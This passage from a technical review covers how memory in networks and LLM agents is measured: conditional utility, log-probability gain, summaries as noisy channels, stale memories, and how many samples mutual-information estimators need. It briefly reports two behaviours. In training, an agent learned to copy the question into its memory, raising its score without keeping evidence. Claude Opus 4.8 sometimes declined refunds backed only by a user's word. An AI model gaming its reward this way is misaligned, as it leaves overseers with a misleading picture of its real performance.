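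The researchers evolved small networks to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so it had to compare readings from different moments. For E, the researchers chose four features: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, how large it was and which way it was moving. They ran evolution 200 times for each of two designs, neural networks and networks of logic gates. At the end of evolution, R correlated with success in the logic networks (0.55) but not in the neural networks (−0.10, not significant).

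The measurement may explain part of this difference. The neural networks' hidden values ranged from −1 to 1, and the researchers reduced each one to its sign before calculating R. They argue that this causes no bias, but their argument holds only if the values are divided much more finely. A network that stored a block's direction as 0.2 or 0.8 would have an R of zero for direction, because both values are positive.

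R measures the information an agent holds, whether or not the agent uses it. If E includes both coin flips in the three-bit memory and the sensors no longer show them, R is 2 bits, and K contributes as much as G. Marstaller and colleagues came closer to measuring use with another quantity, the uncertainty that remains about an agent's next move once its latest sensor reading is known. This uncertainty rose as the networks evolved, especially in the logic networks. Because the networks were deterministic, it could only come from their internal states. If every run starts from the same internal state, this uncertainty equals the sum that Memory Lens would give for the whole history.

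Both methods rely on passive observation and need the probabilities of complete observations, which nobody can estimate by counting when each observation is a page of text. Dann and colleagues suggested manipulating what an agent observes instead. Researchers studying language-model agents now do something similar when they add or restore a memory, as in LACUNA's restoration test.

### Conditional utility

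The conditional utility of a memory m for a task t is the change in reward from adding m to an otherwise identical context:

ΔU(m, t) = reward(t, context with m) − reward(t, context without m).

Suppose the three-bit system always answers 0 unless it has a note of G's value. If G is 1, the note changes a wrong answer to a right one, so its utility is 1. If G is 0, the system would have been right without the note, so its utility is 0. The note's average utility is 0.5, while a note of K's value has a utility of 0 in every episode. A utility of 0 in one episode therefore doesn't show that a memory is useless.

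In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the conditional utility of 60 memories in 1,157 pairings with later questions. Each memory recorded a web agent's visit to one page. A model called the reader answered each question once with the memory and once without it. Both times, its context also contained the same four other pages, all irrelevant to the question.

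The process that wrote the memories had no access to the later questions. Otherwise, a positive utility might only show that a model can work out an answer and pass it on.

For each memory, the researchers compared questions whose answers it contained with control questions of the same type, and with questions chosen at random.

| Questions | Pairs | Accuracy without the memory | Accuracy with the memory | Pairs in which the memory helped |
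|---|---|---|---|---|
| memory contains the answer | 139 | 11.5% | 46.0% | 36.0% |
| control | 146 | 14.4% | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| random | 872 | 20.5% | 26.9% | 9.4% |

When Yang and colleagues compared the first two groups within each memory, the average gain was 0.33 higher for questions whose answers the memory contained (95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.46). Because they had used the correct answers to pick those pairs, this mainly confirms that the method can detect an effect. In a stricter test, a model picked pairs after seeing the page and the question but not the answer. The memory raised accuracy from 15.6 to 50.0 percent on 32 pairs that the model picked, while accuracy fell slightly on 42 control pairs.

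The reader was wrong on 54 percent of the pairs in the first group, even though the memory in its context contained the answer. It recovered a code planted in the memory in 22 of 22 tests, so it could find information in a context of that length.

Some of the changes had little to do with what the memory contained. In the random group, adding a memory corrected 11.8 percent of the wrong answers and made 14.5 percent of the right ones wrong. The study had no condition that added irrelevant text of equal length, so a single pair can't show whether the memory's content changed the answer. Comparing groups reduces this problem if the changes unrelated to content are similar in each group.

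The results for single pairs also changed with the memory's position in the context. When Yang and colleagues moved the memory, 28 of 284 pairs (10 percent) switched between helped, unchanged and hurt. That share is low because most pairs showed no effect in any position. Among the 81 pairs that showed an effect in at least one position, 35 percent switched. The difference between groups was more stable, at 0.50 in a new session and 0.60 with a different reader.

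Adding one memory at a time can miss redundant information, just as erasing one of two copies in a network can. If one page in the context already contains the answer, a second page with the same answer may have a utility of 0. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using context pages that didn't contain the answer, so their gains are probably larger than they would be with a real memory store.

### What a summary leaves out

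Summaries helped much less than the original pages. In a run with 277 pairs, the difference between answer-bearing and control questions was 0.32 for the original pages, 0.06 for summaries and −0.05 for structured records with fields such as action, outcome and lesson. The intervals for summaries and structured records both included zero.

Yang and colleagues also shortened the pages by keeping only the end of each, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The table covers 135 pairs in which the full page contained the answer.

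| Form of the memory | Median length in tokens | Share still containing the answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| full page | 8,344 | 100% | 0.34 |
| last 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 84% | 0.31 |
| last 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 48% | 0.19 |
| end of page, cut to the summary's length | 282 | 29% | 0.08 |
| summary | 282 | 18% | 0.03 |
| structured record | 216 | 13% | −0.04 |

The gain was 0.25 when the summary still contained the answer and −0.02 when it did not. The summaries therefore seem to have failed mostly because the writer left out the answer, not because the reader couldn't use a summary. The result comes from only one writing prompt, and a writer told to keep names and numbers might do better.

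The room that short memories leave for other material did not help here. When the researchers filled it with unrelated pages to make every context the same length, the full text still gained 0.35 and the summary 0.04.

The same method found no measurable effect on two coding benchmarks, even with the full text. The average change was −0.01 on SciCode (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.02) and −0.05 on SWE-bench Verified (−0.17 to 0.07). The second result used only 40 pairs, so a modest benefit is still possible. Because the full text produced no measurable gain, these benchmarks can't show whether summarising does any damage.

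### The probability of the right answer

A right-or-wrong reward misses smaller changes. If a memory raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 40 percent, the model may still choose a wrong one, in which case the conditional utility is 0. The conditional mutual information I(memory; answer | question) captures such changes, but calculating it requires the joint probabilities of all questions, memories and answers, which are not available for ordinary text.

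Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, replace it with the gain on one example:

gain = log P(right answer | question, memory) − log P(right answer | question).

The probabilities come from the language model itself. Han and colleagues divide the gain by the number of tokens in the answer and use the result as a reward to train an agent that reads a long text in chunks.

*PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference with base-2 logarithms and divides it by the number of tokens in the memory.

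If the model's probabilities were correct, the average gain before any division would equal the mutual information. In general, it is

average gain = I(memory; answer | question) + D_without − D_with,

where each D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, without or with the memory. The gain can therefore be positive even if the memory contains no information about the answer. Suppose two answers are equally likely, but the model always gives one of them a probability of 0.9. If an unrelated note makes it give both a probability of 0.5, the average gain is 0.74 bits.

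The model can also ignore a note that contains G, in which case the mutual information is 1 bit but the gain is 0. The gain therefore reflects how the model uses a memory more than what the memory holds. Unlike mutual information, the gain can be negative, so it is useful for detecting misleading memories.

A large change in probability need not cause a large change in accuracy. In a test of PlugMem on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the researchers replaced retrieval with randomly chosen records. The memory that reached the agent averaged 8 tokens, with a gain of −0.38 bits per token. This is about −3 bits per question, equivalent to making the right answer eight times less likely, yet accuracy fell only from 22.1 to 20.0 percent. The two measures can differ this much because an average of logarithms can depend heavily on a few answers that become extremely unlikely.

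Dividing by memory length can also hide how similar the total gains are. The table shows results on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Memory given to the agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Bits per token | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole history | 62.4% | 107,000 | 0.000042 | 4.5 |
| ordinary retrieval | 63.6% | 3,743 | 0.0012 | 4.5 |
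| PlugMem without its condensing step | 72.4% | 9,479 | 0.00058 | 5.5 |
| PlugMem | 75.1% | 363 | 0.016 | 5.8 |

PlugMem provides about 380 times as many bits per token as the whole history, but only about 1.3 times as many bits per question. The token count also leaves out the tokens that the condensing step reads. That step adapts the memory to the current task, so part of the gain may come from a model working out the answer before the agent does. The blind writer in the conditional-utility experiment rules this out.

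Using the gain in training exposes further weaknesses. Han and colleagues found that rewarding it on failed runs made training collapse midway, so they used it only to rank successful runs of the same question. They also had to rescale it, because the possible gain is larger for harder questions. When they measured the gain in the probability of the question instead of the answer, the agent learned to copy the question into its memory, which raised the score without keeping any evidence.

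With these restrictions, training on the gain raised accuracy on LongMemEval to 12.8 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for training on correct answers alone. The low scores are not surprising for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### A summariser as a noisy channel

He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, study systems in which a small model summarises a long context X as a text Z, and a larger model answers from Z. They treat the small model as a noisy channel, a link that passes on a message with some loss. They estimate the mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much information Z carries about X and leaves the answer out of the calculation.

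*What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* explains that final accuracy alone doesn't show whether the summary lost the information or the larger model failed to use it. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures only how much information the summary Z retains about the input X.

The estimates predicted accuracy well across five datasets. Replacing a summariser of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion made answers 1.6 times as accurate and summaries 4.6 times shorter, with 5.4 times as many bits per token. If these figures describe the same summaries, the total information per summary rose by about 17 percent, so most of the gain in bits per token came from shorter text. The larger model's accuracy gain suggests that the information it kept was also more useful.

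Mutual information, I(X; Z), cannot measure which information a summary keeps. A summary that keeps only K has the same mutual information with the three-bit system's history as one that keeps only G. If there are 100 equally likely documents with different titles, a summary that gives only the title has the maximum mutual information, 6.6 bits.

The measure is more likely to predict accuracy when the summariser is given the question first, as in the research systems He and colleagues describe, where a larger model sends it focused queries. The summariser can then leave out most of what the answer doesn't need. An agent that writes a memory before the question is known can't use the question to decide what to keep.

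### Stale memory

A memory can also be harmful because it persists. Suppose a customer's address is one of eight equally likely values and then changes to one of the other seven. An agent whose notes contain only the old address will be wrong every time it uses that address, while a random guess would be right one time in eight. The note persists perfectly and determines the agent's action. It also has 0.19 bits of information about the new address, because it rules out the old value.

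The result is more extreme when G has only two values. If G always flips after the system has stored it, the old value has 1 bit of information about the correct answer and 1 bit about the system's answer. The two answers also share 1 bit, as they do in the working system, but now the system is always wrong. Mutual information is the same whether two values always match or are always opposite. Conditional utility and the gain in probability both turn negative if the old value lowers the system's chance of being right.

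*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents that had to call tools correctly would use the latest version of a fact that had changed. A user gives the agent a fact in one episode, such as an agreed refund. The fact changes in a later episode, and a third episode requires the latest value. Mishra and Mishra checked that the agent could not find this value anywhere else. Without memory, agents almost never succeeded.

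They compared several kinds of memory in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. The table gives average success on changed facts, with the range across the three areas in brackets.

| Memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrieval of past records | 0.48 (0.37–0.70) | 0.58 (0.45–0.70) | 0.72 (0.30–0.95) |
| summary rewritten after each episode | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.97 (0.90–1.00) | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
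| fact store that overwrites old values | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 0.97 (0.90–1.00) | 0.90 (0.70–1.00) |

Retrieval can return the old and new values together without showing which is current. The other two methods usually remove the old value when they store the new one. Agents that received the full transcripts in order succeeded every time, so old values in the context need not cause errors if the order is clear.

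Summaries did well here but badly in the experiment with web pages. This may be because a refund amount stated by a user is obviously worth keeping, while a web page contains many details and the summarizer can't tell which one a later question will need.

In an earlier run with GPT-4.1 mini, retrieval supplied the current value in 55 episodes, but the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them (45 percent). Mishra and Mishra counted a value as used if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person who checked 100 cases agreed with 93 of these judgments. In the other seven, the agent had used the value in a different format, so the true share of ignored values is probably somewhat below 45 percent.

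These failures could come from the old value or from difficulty using the new one. A more direct test added outdated records to agents' memory in customer support tasks. When 30 percent of the records were outdated, success fell by 0.25 for agents that combined a fact store with retrieval and by 0.20 for agents with only the fact store. Only the 0.25 drop remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

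Mishra and Mishra also divided each memory's gain in success by its extra cost. In each area, the best-value memory gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much gain per extra dollar as full transcripts did. This calculation counts a wrong action and no action equally, as failures. An agent that refunds the wrong amount can cost its owner far more than one that asks for help, so the figures understate the harm that stale memory can do.

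Success can also fall because an agent treats a correct memory with caution. Given full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75 percent of the customer-support tasks in which facts had changed. It quoted the latest refund amount but sometimes declined to pay because only the user's word supported the change. The memory had affected what the agent did, but a measure based on whether the amount appears in a tool call would count the memory as ignored.

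## How many samples a mutual-information estimate needs

Most of the values in bits so far come from examples with known probabilities. Researchers studying a trained network or an agent have only recordings, so they must estimate mutual information from those. The number of recordings they need depends on the method, how strongly the variables depend on each other, and what the researchers can safely assume. The figures here are for independent samples, such as one state from each of many separate episodes, and don't apply to successive steps of a single run.

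### Counting

The simplest method is to count how often each pair of values occurs and put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result is usually too high, because in a finite sample some pairs occur more often than others by chance, which looks like a relationship.

The size of this bias follows from the effect of counting on entropy. Suppose a value with probability p has an observed frequency of p + d in N samples. The error d is zero on average, and its average square is p(1 − p)/N. The value contributes −p ln p nats to the entropy, a curve whose second derivative is −1/p. Because the curve bends downward, errors in either direction lower the estimate on average, by about

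½ · (1/p) · p(1 − p)/N = (1 − p)/(2N).

Over m possible values, these errors add up to (m − 1)/(2N). Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If X has |X| possible values, Y has |Y| and every pair can occur, the joint entropy has the largest error. It enters with a minus sign, so the estimate is too high by

[(|X||Y| − 1) − (|X| − 1) − (|Y| − 1)] / (2N) = (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N)

nats, or (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

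The table applies this to two independent 8-bit variables whose values are all equally likely, so their true mutual information is 0. The last column gives the average estimate from counting, calculated without the approximation.

| Samples | Bias according to the formula | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.9 bits | 5.7 bits |
| 10,000 | 4.7 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.47 bits | 0.54 bits |
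| 1,000,000 | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |

The formula is accurate only if the samples outnumber the possible pairs several times over, and there are 65,536 possible pairs here. With 1,000 samples, it gives a bias far above 8 bits, the most the variables could share. Nearly every pair in such a sample occurs only once, so the counts would look much the same even if the variables were strongly related.

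For a network of ten binary neurons, bringing the estimate's bias below 0.05 bits takes about 15 million pairs of successive states, and each extra neuron quadruples that number. Metzner and colleagues, who could compute mutual information directly only for networks up to about this size, also warn that short simulations lead to large errors.

One correction is to subtract the bias that the formula predicts. In the 8-bit example, this leaves an error of 0.07 bits at 100,000 samples, but at 10,000 it turns an estimate of 2.8 bits into −1.9. The correction also assumes that every pair can occur. If Y is always a copy of X, only 256 pairs are possible, and the uncorrected estimate from 100,000 samples is 0.002 bits too low. Subtracting 0.47 bits would make the error much larger. Subtracting an estimate made from shuffled Y values has the same problem, because shuffling creates pairs that cannot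 occur in the real data. Both corrections are therefore risky for measures of persistence, which are highest when a state copies itself reliably.

A better check is to see how the estimate changes with sample size. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, recommend splitting the data into two, three or more equal parts, averaging the estimates from each split, and extrapolating in a straight line to an infinite sample. With a million samples of the 8-bit variables, halving the data roughly doubles the estimate, and the line extrapolates to 0. With 10,000 samples, halving the data raises the estimate from 2.8 to 3.7 bits, and the line extrapolates to 1.9. But a second halving raises the estimate only to 4.6 bits, when a straight line would have reached 5.5. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat such a bend as a sign that the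 estimate is unreliable.

Some estimators need fewer samples than plain counting, but the reduction is limited. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) cites a proof that even the best entropy estimator needs on the order of n/ln n samples for a variable with n possible values. For 65,536 pairs, ln n is about 11, so the best estimator needs roughly one eleventh as many samples as plain counting, ignoring constant factors.

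### Nearest neighbours

Hidden states are usually continuous, so a researcher has to sort their values into bins before counting them. The number of possible combinations of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With only four bins per unit, a pair of successive 32-unit states has 4⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published a method in 2004 that needs no bins. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other sample, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in X and in Y. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The estimate in nats is

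ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Each sample therefore contributes roughly log₂(kN / (n_x n_y)) bits.

Suppose there are 10,000 samples and k is 3. If X and Y are unrelated, a neighbourhood that contains 3 samples in both variables together typically contains about 173 in each variable alone. Its contribution is then close to 0, because 173² is about 3 × 10,000. If the neighbourhood contains only 10 samples in X alone and 10 in Y alone, 3 of the 10 samples that are close in one variable are also close in the other, and the contribution is about 8 bits.

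The method fails when the dependence is strong. If Y equals X plus a little noise, the samples lie in a thin band, and the method can detect how thin it is only if neighbouring samples are closer together than the band's width. Each halving of the width adds one bit of mutual information and doubles the number of samples required. The estimate also can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is about 12 bits for N = 10,000 samples and k = 3, because at least k − 1 other samples always lie within the distance to the kth nearest neighbour in each variable.

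High dimension causes a different failure in nearest-neighbour estimates. If one direction of a hidden state carries G, the bit that the three-bit system must report, and 31 other directions carry unrelated activity, the neighbours depend mostly on that activity. States with the same value of G may then be no closer together than states with different values. Rescaling a unit can also change which states are neighbours, even though it leaves the mutual information unchanged.

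### Learned bounds

Neural networks can learn which directions matter. In a contrastive estimate, a network called a critic gives a score f(x, y) to any pairing of an x with a y. The researcher takes K real pairs, and for each x the critic scores its true partner and the K − 1 others. The estimate is the average of

log₂ [ e^{f(x_i, y_i)} / ( (1/K) Σ_j e^{f(x_i, y_j)} ) ].

Poole, Ozair and colleagues proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that the expected value of this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. The estimate itself can't exceed log₂ K, because the numerator is one of the K positive terms averaged in the denominator, so their ratio is at most K. With 1,024 samples, the estimate can't exceed 10 bits, however good the critic is. Reaching the 212.6 bits that Stepwise Sum requires an agent to remember would take about 10⁶⁴ samples.

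The ceiling is easier to understand if we treat the estimate as a guessing game in which the critic picks each x's true partner from K candidates. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives the estimate as exactly log K minus the critic's log loss in this game. The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log K. With 1,024 candidates, blind guessing gives a loss of 10 bits, so the estimate is 0. If the critic narrows the choice to four equally likely candidates, the loss is 2 bits and the estimate is 8 bits.

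An estimate can also be too low when the true value does not exceed the ceiling. Suppose X and Y share exactly one fair bit. With two pairs, the ceiling is 1 bit, but half the time both pairs have the same value and even a perfect critic cannot tell the partners apart, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. With eight pairs it is 0.90 bits, and with 1,024 it is almost exactly 1. *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a true value below log K is necessary for an accurate estimate, but the eight-pair case, where the ceiling is 3 bits, shows that it is not sufficient.

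Other learned bounds avoid the ceiling but fluctuate much more. One takes the average score f of real pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^f over mismatched pairs. A few rare pairs with high scores can dominate the second average, and a finite sample may contain none of them. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE, a popular estimator of this kind, computes the logarithm from a sample average and so gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. They also describe intermediate bounds with a ceiling of log(K/α), for a chosen α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.01 raises the ceiling for 1,024 samples from 10 to 16.6 bits but increases the variance.

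McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, X and Y. Their own method trains one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. The table shows their results converted to bits.

| True value | Contrastive estimate | MINE | Difference of log losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
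| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

Each batch had 128 samples, so the contrastive estimate could not exceed 7 bits. These results are best cases, because every estimator was trained on a fresh batch at each of 3,000 steps and the researchers tuned it using the true mutual information. The difference of log losses also used the correct family of distributions, though it did almost as well with a wrong one.

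### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

The logarithm of the sample size also limits any method that comes with a general guarantee. McAllester and Stratos consider a method that turns N independent samples into a number. Whatever the distribution, that number must be no greater than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They prove that if N is at least 50, then for every distribution the number is at most

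2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. With 100,000 samples, this is about 40 bits. Guaranteeing 212.6 bits would take about 10³¹ samples.

The proof relies on the fact that a sample without repeats reveals little about how many values are possible. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, N samples will probably all be different, so they can't be used to tell whether it has a thousand times N² values or infinitely many. An estimate that must avoid being too high therefore has to allow for the smaller number, which gives an entropy only a little above 2 ln N. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to estimates of it.

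The theorem does not apply to estimates without a guarantee, such as the difference of log losses. That method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles, 55 bits for sentences and their translations, and about −2.5 bits for shuffled pairs, whose true value is 0. The small negative values confirm that the method can be wrong in either direction.

The theorem also does not apply if the researcher knows one of the distributions, which is often possible in memory experiments. Suppose an experimenter gives an agent 16 random four-digit numbers and trains a decoder to recover them from the agent's state. The numbers have 212.6 bits of entropy by design. Subtracting the decoder's expected log loss from this entropy gives a lower bound on the information about the numbers in the state. The average loss over new episodes is a good estimate of the expected loss.

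The margin of error depends on the largest possible loss. Averaging the decoder's prediction equally with a uniform guess limits the loss to 213.6 bits. With 10,000 test episodes, a standard formula quoted by McAllester and Stratos then gives a margin of 3.5 bits at 99 percent confidence. A perfect decoder would have a loss of at most 1 bit, so the experimenter could guarantee that the state holds at least 208 bits. With the same number of samples and no knowledge of the distribution, no method could reliably guarantee more than 34 bits. Measuring what a large memory holds therefore takes far fewer samples when the experimenter plants known facts. This works equally well for facts the agent never uses.

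### Critics that memorise

A critic trained on a small dataset can memorize the training pairs instead of learning how X and Y depend on each other. Suppose X and Y are long lists of unrelated numbers and there are 256 pairs. A flexible critic can learn to score each of these pairs high and every other combination low. It then matches every pair correctly in a batch of 128, so the estimate reaches its ceiling of 7 bits although the true value is 0. On new pairs the critic does no better than chance, and high scores for wrong matches can make the estimate negative.

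Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated mutual information in data with 500 dimensions on each side and a true value of 4 bits, using 256 samples in one case and 16,384 in the other. In both cases, the estimate on the training data rose past 4 bits with no visible change of pace, so the training curve didn't show when to stop. The estimate on held-out data rose at first and then collapsed.

Dong and colleagues had the same problem when they measured future information in recurrent networks. They stopped training the critic when its estimate on a validation set was best, then reported the estimate on a third set. The third set is needed because the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. Abdelaleem and colleagues also stop when the held-out estimate peaks, but they report the training estimate from that point. They argue that this is less biased when data are scarce, since the aim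 is to estimate the information rather than to predict new samples.

A researcher who wants to claim that a state holds at least a certain amount of information should use the estimate from the third set. Unlike the training estimate, it is a valid lower bound on average. Abdelaleem and colleagues report that their procedure's estimates never significantly exceeded the true value in their experiments, which is reassuring only for similar data.

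### A benchmark of estimators

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods, learned bounds and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The test datasets had known mutual information and were built from standard distributions and from images, and no method was best on all of them.

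Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions, especially when the dependence was strong, and needed the least computation. On raw images they did not finish within the time limit, so the benchmark could not measure their accuracy there. When Foresti and colleagues first compressed the images to 16 numbers with a trained network, the Kraskov method was almost exact. Another nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value every time, as if it had always returned 0. Learned bounds also did much better on compressed images than on raw ones. Compression is a reasonable first step for hidden states too, but it can discard information, so the estimate may understate what the full state holds.

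More data did not eliminate the error in the learned bounds. With one-dimensional variables, the contrastive method's average error fell from between 2.7 and 3.2 nats at 100 samples to about 1.1 nats at 2,000, and was no lower at 10,000. The remaining error is probably due to tests with dependences too strong for the method to measure. Diffusion models were more accurate when mutual information was large, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

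Foresti and colleagues also claim that any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. In their example, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y is whichever of n equal parts of that range contains X. The mutual information is log n, and seeing every part takes at least n samples. They conclude that N samples can never give an estimate above log N.

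This argument holds for counting, but not for every method. One can estimate the number of equally likely values from how often they repeat, long before seeing them all. In the benchmark, a diffusion model trained on 100,000 samples estimated about 100 nats for a 64-dimensional Gaussian example whose true value is 128, although ln 100,000 is only 11.5. Its estimates for other 64-dimensional distributions were between 50 and 82 nats. The model relies on the data being smooth. Foresti and colleagues calculate that the number of samples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, if the information per dimension is bounded.

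Two further difficulties in their analysis concern the data more than the estimator. The first is that small numerical errors matter when two variables are almost perfectly correlated. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits, and an error in the sixth decimal place of the correlation changes this noticeably. Rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic are about that large. The second difficulty is that a few rare cases may carry much of the information. Suppose an agent receives a four-digit code to store in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no code, and an estimate from a sample without one would miss this use of memory.

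### Data with few relevant dimensions

Recent methods need far fewer samples if the dependence between two variables involves only a few dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this with 500-dimensional data that depended on 10, 100 or 500 underlying variables, always with a true mutual information of 4 bits. With 10 underlying variables, they recovered almost the exact value from 256 samples. With 100, they recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 the estimate was unreliable at every sample size they tried.

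For Gaussian data, one derivation gives a minimum sample count on the order of d²/I, where d is the number of underlying dimensions and I is the mutual information. For d = 100 and 4 bits, this is about 2,500. Since 100,000 samples were not enough to recover the full value, the formula is better read as the number of samples at which an estimator begins to detect a dependence. Spreading 4 bits over 100 dimensions leaves only 0.04 bits in each, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

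A more realistic test used images of handwritten digits. Each sample paired two altered images of the same digit, so the only information they shared was which of the ten digits they showed, or 3.3 bits. With 16,384 samples, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. About 500 samples were enough to detect that the images were related, but with fewer than about 4,000 the procedure would underestimate how much information they shared.

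The contrastive ceiling remains regardless of the number of dimensions. When the true value was 8 bits and each batch had 128 samples, the contrastive estimates stopped near 7 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues also introduced critics that add noise to their internal representations, which limits how precisely they can memorise individual samples. Combined with a bound that has no ceiling, these critics recovered the 8 bits from a few hundred samples. The researchers tested them only up to about 10 bits.

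In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of relevant dimensions by compressing X and Y to a few numbers each and looking for the fewest that preserve the mutual information. The usual critic, which multiplies the two compressed lists entry by entry and adds the products, overestimates this count. It needed five dimensions for four-dimensional Gaussian data, and many more than one for a one-dimensional mixture of clusters. Replacing the multiplication with a small network gave the right answer in both cases.

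They also found a way to avoid testing every size. They train one model with 64 dimensions, measure how strongly the compressed X and Y vary together in each direction, and calculate

(Σσ)² / Σσ²,

where the σ are the singular values that express these strengths. If four are equal and the rest are zero, the result is 4. It settled on the right number with about 1,000 samples in both examples.

Like effective state-size, this counts dimensions rather than bits, but only the dimensions related to a chosen future. For a recurrent network that tracks a moving object, it is plausible to assume that there are only a few relevant dimensions, since position and velocity may be all that matters. That assumption is harder to justify for an agent's notes, because each stored name or number can matter separately. A straight line in the test with smaller samples is some evidence for the assumption, but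 Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that the line can look straight even when the critic is too weak to find the dependence.

### Nostalgia and other differences

Nostalgia, past information minus future information, is harder to estimate than either of its terms. Most learned estimates are lower bounds, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose a state has 40 bits of past information and 12 bits of future information. Contrastive estimates from 1,024 samples could be 10 bits for both, making the estimated nostalgia zero when the true value is 28 bits. The error can also go the other way. If another state has 5 bits of each, but a weak critic captures only 2 of the 5 bits about the future, the estimated nostalgia is 3 bits when the true value is zero.

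To bound nostalgia from above, one needs an upper bound on past information and a lower bound on future information. To bound it from below, one needs the reverse. An upper bound on past information is available if the researcher adds known noise to the state, because the probability of each noisy state given each past is then known. Poole and colleagues use these probabilities in place of a critic. For K samples of a past x and a noisy state z, the lower bound is the average of

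log₂ [ p(z_i | x_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j p(z_i | x_j) ) ].

Leaving the true past x_i out of the sum and dividing by K − 1 instead of K gives an upper bound, which can be far above the lower bound. In a sample of 1,024 pasts, if each noisy state is a million times less likely under any other past than under its own, the lower bound is 10 bits and the upper bound is 19.9 bits.

Dong and colleagues had upper and lower bounds for past information but only a lower bound for future information, because nobody can write down the probability of a future given a network's state. These bounds alone can show that a network has little nostalgia, but showing that it has a lot also requires an upper bound for future information. For the oscillator in their experiment, theory gives the exact predictive information, which future information cannot exceed. No such value exists for hand-drawn sketches, so the claim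 that a network stores more than it needs has weaker support there.

Counting avoids the problem of bounds, but it biases the estimates of past and future information by different amounts. In a deterministic network, each past leads to just one state, so few combinations of past and state are possible and the estimate of past information is almost unbiased. Many combinations of state and future may be possible, which biases the estimate of future information upward. If 256 equally likely states are independent of 256 equally likely futures, counting with 100,000 samples overestimates future information by about 0.54 bits and underestimates nostalgia by nearly the same amount.

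The difference between two estimates is less precise than either one, even when both are unbiased. If past information is 8.0 ± 0.3 bits and future information is 7.5 ± 0.3 bits, with independent errors, then nostalgia, their difference, is 0.5 ± 0.4 bits. Each term is accurate to about 4 percent, but the error in the difference is almost as large as the difference.

Conditional mutual information has the same weakness, since it is also a difference between two terms. When it is estimated by counting, the bias is multiplied by the number of values that Z can take, because each value of Z needs its own table of pairs. For a binary memory slot, bringing the predicted bias down to 0.05 bits takes about 14 samples without conditioning, but about 720,000 when conditioning on a current input with 50,000 equally likely tokens.

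## Long histories, dependent samples and guarantees

The sample sizes in the last section assume independent samples and a fixed number of possible values. Sequences break both assumptions, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and the number of possible pasts grows with every step. A precise average can also obscure rare futures, which may be the only ones where a stored bit matters.

### How much history to include

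A source with 4 symbols has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories of ten steps. The table shows how this affects estimates of active information storage when the source has no memory and the true value is therefore 0. The symbols are equally likely, and the researcher counts 10,000 independent samples, each made up of a history and the symbol after it.

| History length | Possible histories | Average estimate |
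|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.003 bits |
| 4 | 256 | 0.06 bits |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.25 bits |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.92 bits |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1.89 bits |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1.99 bits |

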